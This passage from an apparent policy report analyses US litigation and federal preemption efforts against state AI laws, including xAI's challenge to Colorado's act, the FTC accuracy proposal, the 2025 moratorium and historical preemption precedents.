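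Even the narrower law's rules are in dispute. The attorney general's office published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that several provisions went beyond the statute and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this would not bind later enforcement decisions and that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. At the hearing, EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

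SB 26-189 was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reviewed it on 20 November. The court record up to mid-November contains no injunction request from xAI, as one would expect if Colorado had not yet adopted final rules. The law could therefore take effect in January while the April order still prevents Weiser from enforcing it. Lawyers describe the order's scope differently. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) says Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording does not limit it to one company.

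### Which legal theories would reach a frontier law

xAI's complaint relies on equal protection, vagueness, interstate commerce and free speech. No court has ruled on any of these arguments in the Colorado case. If one succeeded, the danger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would depend on which it was.

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause limits when government may treat people differently by race, sex or other protected traits. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department pleaded only equal protection claims, in two counts. In the first, the department argues that liability for unequal outcomes forces companies to adjust their models by race and sex, which in hiring would mean discriminating against someone else. In the second, it argues that the law's diversity exception authorizes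 discrimination outright.

Neither count would work against a frontier safety law such as SB 53, which concerns stolen model weights and catastrophic accidents. A developer can comply with it without considering anyone's race or sex. The department also had an automatic right to join xAI's case because xAI had raised an equal protection claim. If a company sued over SB 53 without such a claim, the department would need another basis for joining.

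**Vagueness.** Due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. xAI says that Colorado did not define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination", "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care" clearly enough, which left too much to the attorney general. A ruling on this ground would mostly concern Colorado's own wording. SB 53, by contrast, uses a numerical threshold to determine whom it covers, although a company could still dispute what counts as a catastrophic risk. A ruling that "reasonable care" is too vague for AI would do more harm, because it would discourage states from including a general duty of care in future frontier laws.

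**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Citing this rule, xAI argues that Colorado's law regulates development that takes place entirely outside the state, because it applies to any AI system that affects even one Colorado resident. xAI also argues that the burden far exceeds any local benefit, because a developer might have to retrain its model for the whole country.

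Both arguments could also be made against frontier laws. Illinois and New York regulate companies that train models in other states, much as Colorado does. California is in a better position because many developers are based there, including xAI in Palo Alto. The burden argument would be weaker against all three states' laws, because writing a safety plan costs far less than retraining a model, and frontier developers already publish such plans, as Bullock pointed out. The benefit of these laws is harder to assess, since a state can't show that its law prevented a catastrophe and most of the people it might save live elsewhere.

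The Justice Department left interstate commerce out of its Colorado complaint, as Cooper and colleagues observe. Yet the executive order had described state AI laws in general as regulating beyond their borders, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), and had directed the department to bring Commerce Clause challenges. The most likely explanation is that the department's right to join the case rested on equal protection. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the department would not use the commerce argument against a frontier law.

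The free speech theory poses the most serious threat to frontier laws, but only in its objection to compelled disclosure. xAI mainly complains that the duty to avoid discrimination would force it to retrain Grok or add guardrails so that the model's answers reflect Colorado's views. The three frontier laws don't prescribe what a model must say about contested subjects. But xAI also objects to the disclosures Colorado required, arguing that the state may not compel a company to speak, and frontier laws consist largely of disclosure requirements. If a state can't make a developer describe its risks of discrimination, the developer will argue that the state can't make it describe its catastrophic risks either.

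A lawsuit in California is already a better test of that argument. In December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. The district court refused a preliminary injunction, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. If California wins on that basis, SB 53 will be easier to defend, but a broad win for xAI would give any developer an argument against publishing its frontier framework. California defends AB 2013 as a way of informing users, so a consumer protection case could set the precedent for a frontier law.

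### The FTC proposal of July 2026

Colorado's law remained a federal target after the state repealed it. On 1 July 2026, seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The executive order had required the agency to publish such a statement by March. According to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025), the order alleged that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results", and the FTC had to turn that complaint into a legal theory.

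The theory starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument. AI companies tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal deceives those customers. Compliance with a state law is no defense, because a state law that requires the deception conflicts with the FTC Act and is preempted.

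A company could avoid liability by disclosing what it had done in a way customers would notice. A sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough. Ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", would not by themselves count as deception.

Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination that the proposal criticized. The FTC acknowledged that Colorado had replaced the ban but said that "the new version poses many of the same concerns", because developers might still be liable when customers used their products to discriminate and might alter their models to avoid liability.

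*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) makes the best case that the FTC's proposal would preempt very little. Moriarty, who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, notes that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing its adjustments. That leaves the FTC to argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purposes of the FTC Act, a kind of preemption that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The proposal does not identify any state law that conflicts with the Act.

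The proposal would still warn companies that the FTC might sue them if they changed a model to satisfy a state and did not make that clear. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant quoted by Stateline, was probably right to describe its real effect as "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

In principle, the theory could extend to safety rules. Suppose a state required models to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent. The law would then cause the user to get a less complete answer than the model could have given. Twenty-one attorneys general raised a similar point in a joint comment from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), noting that AI companies already alter outputs to keep their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The FTC would have trouble calling such refusals deceptive, though, because users can reasonably expect them and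 companies describe them openly. A law like SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans, would make the secrecy that the FTC objects to less likely.

That joint comment is also modest evidence that consumer laws can create allies. Its signatories include Weiser and the attorneys general of all three states with frontier safety laws. They were responding to an attack on a Colorado consumer law, but their argument that the FTC cannot preempt state law through a policy statement would protect the laws of all four states.

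### Whether Colorado drew the attack or absorbed it

On one reading, Colorado's law turned the administration against state AI laws in general. The executive order used Colorado's law as its chief example and created a task force to challenge state AI laws of every kind. The task force can sue over SB 53 as easily as over a discrimination law. Colorado's own leaders had also called the law flawed, which made it easier to present state regulation as something even its supporters regretted.

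The opposite reading is that Colorado drew attacks away from frontier laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act had already been enacted when the Justice Department chose its first case, but it targeted a Colorado law that had not taken effect and that legislators were about to rewrite. Explaining the choice, Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, accused Colorado of advancing "a radical, far left worldview", an accusation that would hardly fit a frontier safety rule such as a requirement to report the theft of model weights.

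The record of lawsuits fits the second reading better. The Colorado suit, in late April 2026, was the department's first case against state AI regulation, so it had not sued over any frontier safety law by then. It does not appear to have done so since, although the evidence for the autumn is thin. Stateline's July account of the federal campaign mentions only the Colorado suit. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March, which might have shown whether frontier laws would be targeted next, but it had not done so by the end of April.

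xAI's own choices are similar. It calls itself "a leading frontier AI developer", yet besides Colorado's law it has challenged California's training-data law and, in July 2026, a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a court refused to suspend the Minnesota law in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue. None of the three is a frontier safety law.

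This does not show that Colorado's law protected frontier laws from attack. Frontier developers may have left SB 53 alone simply because it requires little beyond what they were already doing, in which case there was no attack to divert. The weeks after the May repeal offer a partial test. If Colorado's law had been the main source of hostility, replacing it should have eased the pressure on other states. If it had been drawing attacks away from frontier laws, those attacks should have shifted to them.

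The FTC kept criticizing Colorado, which suggests that the administration valued the state as an example regardless of what its law required. In Congress, however, the FRONTIER Act, introduced later that July, would have spared most of what remained of Colorado's law and overridden much of SB 53. Complaints about Colorado can't explain a bill that treats the two laws this way, and Colorado's notoriety did nothing to prevent it.

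Colorado's law did most of its damage to consumer AI legislation. Tyler Thompson, a Denver lawyer quoted by Stateline, expects states to turn to narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes and children's safety. Legislation on frontier AI kept advancing in New York and Illinois, but Colorado's law helped the administration justify a litigation task force that could later be used against those frontier laws.

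The next stage of xAI's case could change this assessment. EPIC thinks that SB 26-189 may have made some or all of the original claims moot, because it removed many of the provisions xAI challenged. If xAI files an amended complaint, its equal protection claims will probably be weaker, and the remaining duties it can challenge will mostly be those to notify consumers and those requiring developers to give deployers documentation. The main question would then be whether a state can compel an AI company to disclose information about its product. Frontier laws depend on the answer far more than they did on Colorado's definition of discrimination.

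## The failed federal moratorium and the December 2025 executive order

Colorado's law made state regulation of AI harder to defend. The best evidence that consumer laws can have the opposite effect is the defeat of the federal moratorium in July 2025. The moratorium would have kept states from enforcing AI laws, including any frontier safety laws they passed, for ten years. Most of its opponents wanted to protect children, patients, musicians and consumers. California enacted SB 53, a frontier safety law, less than three months after the moratorium was defeated.

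### What the moratorium would have blocked

House Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) set out the supporters' case and acknowledged that this route was risky. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills, so the sponsors had to connect the moratorium to federal money.

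The text barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Under its broad definitions, an AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computation that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, which would cover a credit score.

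The moratorium would have let states keep laws that removed legal obstacles to AI or sped up permits for it. States could not have imposed substantive requirements on a system's design, performance, data handling, documentation or liability, except through generally applicable laws. Frontier safety laws consist largely of documentation requirements, so the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing them. Frazier and Thierer wanted that result, and cited New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill on AI safety protocols as examples of what would happen without a moratorium. They warned that the cost of separate reports and audits would add up for smaller developers.

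The Senate changed the proposal twice. It first tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so that only states accepting a share of $500 million in new money would be bound by it. In late June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it from ten years to five. Their version exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, provided these did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, saying the text would still let technology companies exploit children and creators. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

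### Who opposed it and on what grounds

Forty attorneys general from both parties warned Congress in a May 2025 letter that the moratorium would be destructive of "reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms associated with AI", according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025). They said it endangered hundreds of existing and pending laws, including provisions in some privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated decisions. The phrase "known harms" describes consumer law well but hardly covers a catastrophe that has not happened.

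More than 260 state legislators also objected and called the measure "reckless", according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Musicians had a law to defend in Tennessee, Blackburn's state, where the ELVIS Act of 2024 prohibits the unauthorized commercial reproduction of an artist's voice. Some Republicans objected mainly to Congress overriding the states.

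*Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned Senate Commerce Committee brief against the moratorium, suggests which arguments opponents thought would persuade senators. It describes six areas of state law that would suffer, including traffic rules for self-driving cars, medical licensing, predatory lending and children's safety. It also gives five cases, among them an insurer accused of using AI to deny claims and a 14-year-old who died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. None of the 11 examples involves a frontier model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

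The brief also quotes three letters to Congress. The attorneys general complained that the bill would leave Americans unprotected, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and other national organizations argued that people trust new technology more when companies are held accountable for harm. In the passage quoted from the third letter, Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance defended "protections that consumers need". Encode had campaigned on catastrophic risk and been a sponsor of SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier bill, but it signed on to a consumer argument when it needed Republican votes.

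A few opponents raised longer-term concerns. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill, said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in the *New York Times*. But opponents rarely cited catastrophic risk. They usually cited consumer protection, often together with states' rights and the lack of any federal law.

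These documents are advocacy, and their writers may have feared more than they said. That would not weaken the case for consumer laws as a shield, because even people worried about catastrophe would then have found consumer harms more persuasive. A better objection is that the public might have defended children and musicians even without state laws protecting them. But existing laws gave both the attorneys general, who had statutes to enforce, and Tennessee's musicians, who could name the law they stood to lose, a specific reason to fight.

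### How much the defeat protected frontier laws

The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. A day earlier, a five-year moratorium with exemptions had seemed to have a real chance of passing. Once Blackburn abandoned that compromise, Republican senators had little reason to defend a provision that was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to delete it.

The final Senate version would also have threatened frontier laws less than the House text. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, explains that it put broadband funds at risk only in states that chose to take some of the new $500 million. He quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who predicted that "wealthy progressive states like California and New York" would refuse the money and keep enforcing their technology laws. If that prediction was right, the two states closest to enacting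 frontier safety laws could have gone ahead anyway. The consumer coalition helped those two states more by defeating the House version, which no state could have avoided by turning down a grant.

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. President Trump endorsed the idea and complained that some states wanted to embed "DEI ideology" in AI models, an objection to anti-discrimination laws like Colorado's. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, told Quinlan that the leaders were ignoring an outcry from state legislators and from groups concerned with children's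 safety, consumers, civil rights and states' rights. Walter did not mention AI safety groups, although some also opposed preemption.

The attempt failed in early December. This time there was an enacted frontier law to protect, because Newsom had signed SB 53 in September. That makes the defense-bill episode better evidence than the 99-1 vote in one respect, though the public record is thinner. Scalise had not released any text when Quinlan wrote, and leaders dropped the idea without a recorded vote to show who stopped it.

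### What the executive order directed

Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025, days after the defense-bill attempt failed. The Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones.

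The signed order criticized only Colorado's law by name, but its instructions also covered frontier laws. Commerce's list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and disclosure and reporting are SB 53's main requirements. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Bullock, analyzing a leaked draft with the same provision, presumed the provision was aimed at SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

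Both routes have legal problems. Bullock found no statute that clearly lets the FCC regulate AI developers. The task force could argue that state laws burden interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court generally limited such claims to laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. An older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), also lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that bills like the RAISE Act were unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replied that this is a policy judgment for New York's legislature, and expected the best-known frontier laws to survive.

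The order's strongest tool was the threat to withhold federal money from states. Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet, and about $21 billion of it was not needed for building networks. The order directed the Commerce Department to deny these "non-deployment" funds to states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allowed. It also directed every agency to assess whether it could attach a similar condition to its discretionary grants, so that a state that already had such a law would have to promise not to enforce it.

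States would have a reasonable case against such conditions. Bullock cites a November 2025 ruling by a federal court in Rhode Island that the Transportation Department could not require grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The court held that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. But a state that won could still wait years for its money, and Bullock thinks the prospect of delay might discourage some legislatures.

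### Which of the ordered actions had happened

| Ordered action | Due | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Formed on 9 January; joined the suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce list of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently still unpublished in September |
| Commerce conditions on broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | States losing money still unnamed in September |
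| FTC statement on deception and state law | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; comments due by 31 July |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline running without the list |
| White House recommendation to Congress | No date set | Released on 20 March |

Sources disagree about whether Commerce has published its list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* says Commerce published it on 11 March and named both Colorado's law and SB 53. If that were true, the administration would have formally targeted a frontier law. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had not completed or announced the list, and on 22 June the Washington Legal Foundation described it as still unpublished.

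Later reporting also contradicts the wiki. In early September, Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* said the Commerce Department still had to specify which states would lose money because of their AI laws. The wiki's date is the deadline in the executive order, so its entry may describe what people expected the department to publish. The latest reports, from September 2026, suggest that the list had still not appeared.

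The broadband conditions have been delayed for a separate reason. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, announced on 6 March that it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it decided to spend some of the $21 billion on homes and businesses that still lacked service, and to settle other uses once it had a better idea of the cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) describes a process that could take up to 277 days, running into June 2027. States were still waiting for an answer on 30 September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

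The threat to withhold money worked in at least one state even without a list of onerous laws. In May 2026, Louisiana's AI bills stopped after the White House threatened the state's broadband funds, according to the headline of *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). *New BEAD*, from the broadband consultant's blog POTs and PANs, estimates that Louisiana had about $856 million at stake. Its legislators could not know which laws would count as onerous, so the safe choice was to pass nothing.

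The funding threat falls hardest on poorer Republican states, which need the money and want to avoid a fight with Trump. California, New York and Illinois are less exposed. The threat may therefore leave existing frontier laws in place but make them harder to defend, because it discourages the Republican legislators whose own AI laws made opposition to preemption bipartisan.

The order has not stopped state lawmaking in general. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months later. Republicans in Congress have also resisted the funding condition. Senators Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia introduced a bill to make the NTIA release the money to the states, and two Kentucky Republicans introduced a matching bill in the House.

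### The dispute over "generally applicable" laws

Nearly every serious preemption proposal includes an exemption for generally applicable laws. Frazier and Thierer cited this exemption to argue that the moratorium would leave people protected, because fraud, civil-rights and product-defect law would still apply to AI. The Senate Commerce brief replied that the exemption did not save any laws.

The brief's argument depends on the wording of the moratorium, which exempted a requirement under a generally applicable law only if the state imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions. Often no such system exists, because AI usually replaces a person. A program that recommends surgery does the work of a doctor, and the law on licensing doctors was not written for machines. The text quoted in the brief also joins its exceptions with "and", so on a literal reading a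 law would have to satisfy all of them, including the one for laws whose main purpose is to help AI. Frazier and Thierer treated each exception as sufficient on its own, which is surely what the drafters intended. They added that courts might resolve an ambiguity in the states' favour.

Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, concluded that experts agree on little about what makes a law generally applicable, beyond the basic idea that it does not single out AI. SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it puts new duties specifically on AI companies. The ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It prohibits copying an artist's voice by any technological means, but Tennessee passed it because AI had made copying easy. Courts could also disagree about whether an old law qualifies if it happens to burden AI more than other technologies. Bullock found no past cases that would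 settle these questions and expected years of litigation.

Supporters of the moratorium advised states to avoid it by writing laws that do not mention AI. Frazier and Thierer suggested that a state worried about discrimination in AI lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision systems used by lenders. The moratorium might still have blocked such a law, because it explicitly covered automated decision systems. A law covering all lending decisions, including those made by people, would have been safer.

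Many consumer laws could survive in that form. A ban on deceiving customers or discriminating against tenants applies whether or not a computer is involved. Frontier safety laws have no generally applicable equivalent, because they exist to regulate the training and release of the most capable AI models. An exemption for generally applicable laws would therefore preserve at least some consumer protection but almost no frontier safety regulation.

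### How exemptions could divide the coalition

Exempting particular subjects from preemption could have the same effect more directly. If popular opponents such as parents' groups and musicians defeated the moratorium, a later bill could exempt the laws they care about and leave frontier laws with fewer defenders. The consumer laws that protected state authority in 2025 would then help preemption pass, because its drafters would know which groups they had to satisfy.

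Cruz tried this with the five-year compromise. It failed because Blackburn concluded the exemptions were too weak. To be exempt, a children's safety law could not unduly burden AI, and companies could have litigated that condition for years. An exemption without it might have kept Blackburn's vote.

Section 8 of the executive order told White House officials to draft a law preempting state AI rules, except those on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. It left room for further exemptions. The order's opening section also promised that a national framework would protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. These commitments address much of what Blackburn and other opponents of the moratorium had demanded, but none of them mentions catastrophic risk.

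Section 8 limits only what the White House may propose to Congress. It does not restrict the task force, the Commerce list or the funding conditions, so the Justice Department could still sue over a state's child-safety law for chatbots, and Commerce could still list one as onerous.

On 20 March 2026 the White House released the recommendation, a four-page framework that Axios described as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", leaving Congress to decide which burdens are undue. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers in states with leading AI laws objected to losing both safety and anti-discrimination rules. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework.

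Blackburn's later position is the best evidence that exemptions and federal protections could win over former opponents. In 2025 Blackburn, whose withdrawal doomed the moratorium, said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed protections of its own. In March 2026 she released a draft AI bill that would preempt conflicting state laws in order "to solve the patchwork of state laws". She had therefore objected to the moratorium's terms, and was willing to override states under a federal law she had written.

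The attorneys general have been more reliable allies. In December 2025, 22 states and the District of Columbia, including Arizona, Tennessee and Utah, asked the FCC not to preempt any state AI rules, according to POTs and PANs. In September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development without preempting the states, and to let them enforce the federal rules. Their letter cited recent incidents and a potential threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, and called for development at "an intentional pace", according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). These concerns are much closer to the ones behind frontier laws than the "known harms" of 2025 were.

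The number of signatures fell from 40 to 26, but the later letter also asked for federal regulation of AI development, which an official who opposed the moratorium might not want. The incidents may also have changed the attorneys general's minds more than any experience with consumer law did. The letter's timing is still significant because the FRONTIER Act had proposed two months earlier to leave most consumer AI laws alone while displacing frontier ones, and these 26 attorneys general still asked Congress not to preempt state regulation.

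## Federal preemption of state law in privacy and earlier technologies

Members of Congress tried twice in 2025 to override state AI laws. If such attempts usually succeed once several states have regulated a technology, each new consumer AI law makes a federal statute more likely, and that statute could also displace state laws on frontier AI. Earlier technologies provide some evidence for this worry. Consumer privacy, the closest parallel to AI, provides much less, because 23 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws and Congress has not replaced them.

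### What the Carnegie study found

In their September 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed how Congress had treated state laws on earlier technologies. They found three main reasons for preemption: conflicting laws were fragmenting a national industry, one state was in effect setting the rules for the whole country, or the subject called for federal expertise. These are their main cases:

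| Technology | What prompted Congress | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, 1958 | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft | Federal airspace rules replaced it |
| Vehicle emissions, 1965–67 | More states considered limits after California set some | Federal standards overrode it, with a waiver for California |
| Nuclear power | Reactor accidents in 1961 and 1966 | A federal agency took over safety |
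| Medical devices, 1976 | High-profile accidents, in part | Congress expressly preempted it |
| Airlines, 1978 | A decision to rely on competition | States lost power over rates, routes and services |
| Nutrition labels, from the late 1980s | Numerous states considered labeling bills | States could enforce the federal rules but not change them |
| Genetically modified food, 2014–16 | Vermont required labels | A weaker federal standard replaced it |

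State lawmaking was the main trigger in three of the seven cases: car emissions and the two kinds of food label. California set the country's first car emission limits in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits.

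Congress acted almost entirely in response to Vermont's labeling law. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed the federal statute that replaced it. No other state had a labeling law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states passed similar ones, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that Congress acts against a single state when its rule is flawed and likely to spread. They thought there were reasonable criticisms of Colorado's discrimination law, but it was not spreading after Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas passed a narrower statute. Even so, Bullock (2025) observed in *AI Federalism* that Colorado's law had generated considerable support for broad preemption before it took effect. A state law can evidently build support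 for preemption without causing Congress to enact it.

Major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan. Passing them required a deal between supporters of regulation and an industry that feared multiplying state requirements more than a single federal rule. With nutrition labels, state officials worried that federal rules would be weak, and the first Bush administration initially doubted that preemption was necessary. Legislators reached a deal after writing strict rules and letting states enforce them. Congress has rarely preempted a whole policy area, and it has usually replaced state rules with a federal one.

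The study is a qualitative history, and Fu and Phillips-Robins do not explain how they chose their cases. Congress acted in every case. The study therefore shows what preemption looks like when it happens, but can't show how often state laws lead to it, because it leaves out technologies that many states regulated and Congress did not.

Fu and Phillips-Robins's findings are less reassuring for frontier laws than for consumer laws. They thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for AI model development, where companies sell one product nationwide and federal agencies have expertise in weapons and national security. They suggested that federal law, and perhaps preemption, could naturally begin with transparency rules. Three weeks later, California signed SB 53, which is mostly a transparency law. On this reasoning, Congress would have grounds to preempt frontier laws even if no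 state had regulated chatbots.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for that outcome. According to Bullock, courts interpreted federal law as displacing state rules on building and operating nuclear plants, as well as state rules motivated by concern about radiation, but left many other state laws on the plants in place. The FRONTIER Act would divide authority over AI in much the same way.

### Airlines, clean air and internet taxes

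The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the best precedent for a federal law that bars state regulation while imposing little of its own. Congress had decided that competition would serve passengers better than government control of fares, so it cut federal regulation and barred the states from replacing it with theirs. Supporters of an AI moratorium could say they wanted the same thing.

Bullock replies that the airline act was far narrower. It left states free to regulate many matters, including airport zoning, liability for damaged luggage and the duties of airport security staff. An equivalent of the 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law about airplanes. Congress also acted in 1978 after decades of state and federal regulation, when it knew which rules it wanted to remove. The precedent therefore suggests that Congress might one day bar a specific kind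 of AI rule that experience has shown to be harmful, but it gives little support for barring nearly all AI rules in advance.

Opponents of preemption prefer the Clean Air Act as a precedent. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the progressive Center for American Progress, presents it as a model of a federal floor that states may exceed. That description fits factories and power plants better than new cars. For cars, the federal standard is a ceiling with an exception for California, whose stricter rules other states may copy. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that carmakers could handle two standards but not more.

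California got its exception because its limits were older than the federal ones. A state that regulates AI early might get similar treatment, but only for the subject it has regulated, so a state with an early chatbot law could get an exemption for its chatbot rules but not for frontier rules. The car exception also depends on a federal waiver. More than a dozen states had adopted California's clean-car and clean-truck rules, but by the time Alvarez wrote in November 2025, California no longer had the waiver they depended on. An AI law that let states go further only with federal permission would have the same weakness.

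The Internet Tax Freedom Act covers a much smaller subject. Congress passed it in 1998 to stop states from taxing internet access, and Alvarez notes that supporters of AI preemption frequently cite it. She contrasts its clear scope and expiry date with the moratorium's vague definitions. However, Congress renewed the original three-year ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Any temporary preemption of AI laws, such as the three-year preemption in the June 2026 draft that Roll Call described, could also become permanent.

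The nearest AI equivalent of the tax act may be a proposal by Dean Ball, which Bullock considered roughly balanced. Congress would set transparency requirements for frontier developers that are slightly stronger than the states' own. In exchange, it would preempt state laws in four areas for three years: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The states would mostly be giving up consumer laws in return for a national frontier law. Consumer laws would help frontier governance in such a deal because industry would accept frontier rules to be rid of them, though supporters of the consumer laws would have good reason to feel betrayed.

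### The failed federal privacy bills

In August 2022, five states had comprehensive privacy laws, which give people rights over the data that companies in most industries hold about them. By June 2026, 23 states did, according to LaCasse, a reporter for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Businesses complained about the patchwork of state laws throughout those years. If the Carnegie study is right, this should have been a good time for Congress to act.

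Disputes over preemption and the private right of action stood in the way of a national law. A private right of action lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law instead of relying on officials to do it. Consumer advocates wanted this right partly because they doubted that government agencies would enforce the law vigorously. Business groups wanted one national rule but feared that private lawsuits would cost more than the patchwork of state laws.

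The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 offered each side something. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) explains that the bill would have generally preempted state privacy laws but preserved 16 categories of state law and a few specific statutes, including the Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints. Individuals could have sued starting two years after enactment, and an earlier version had made them wait four years, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2.

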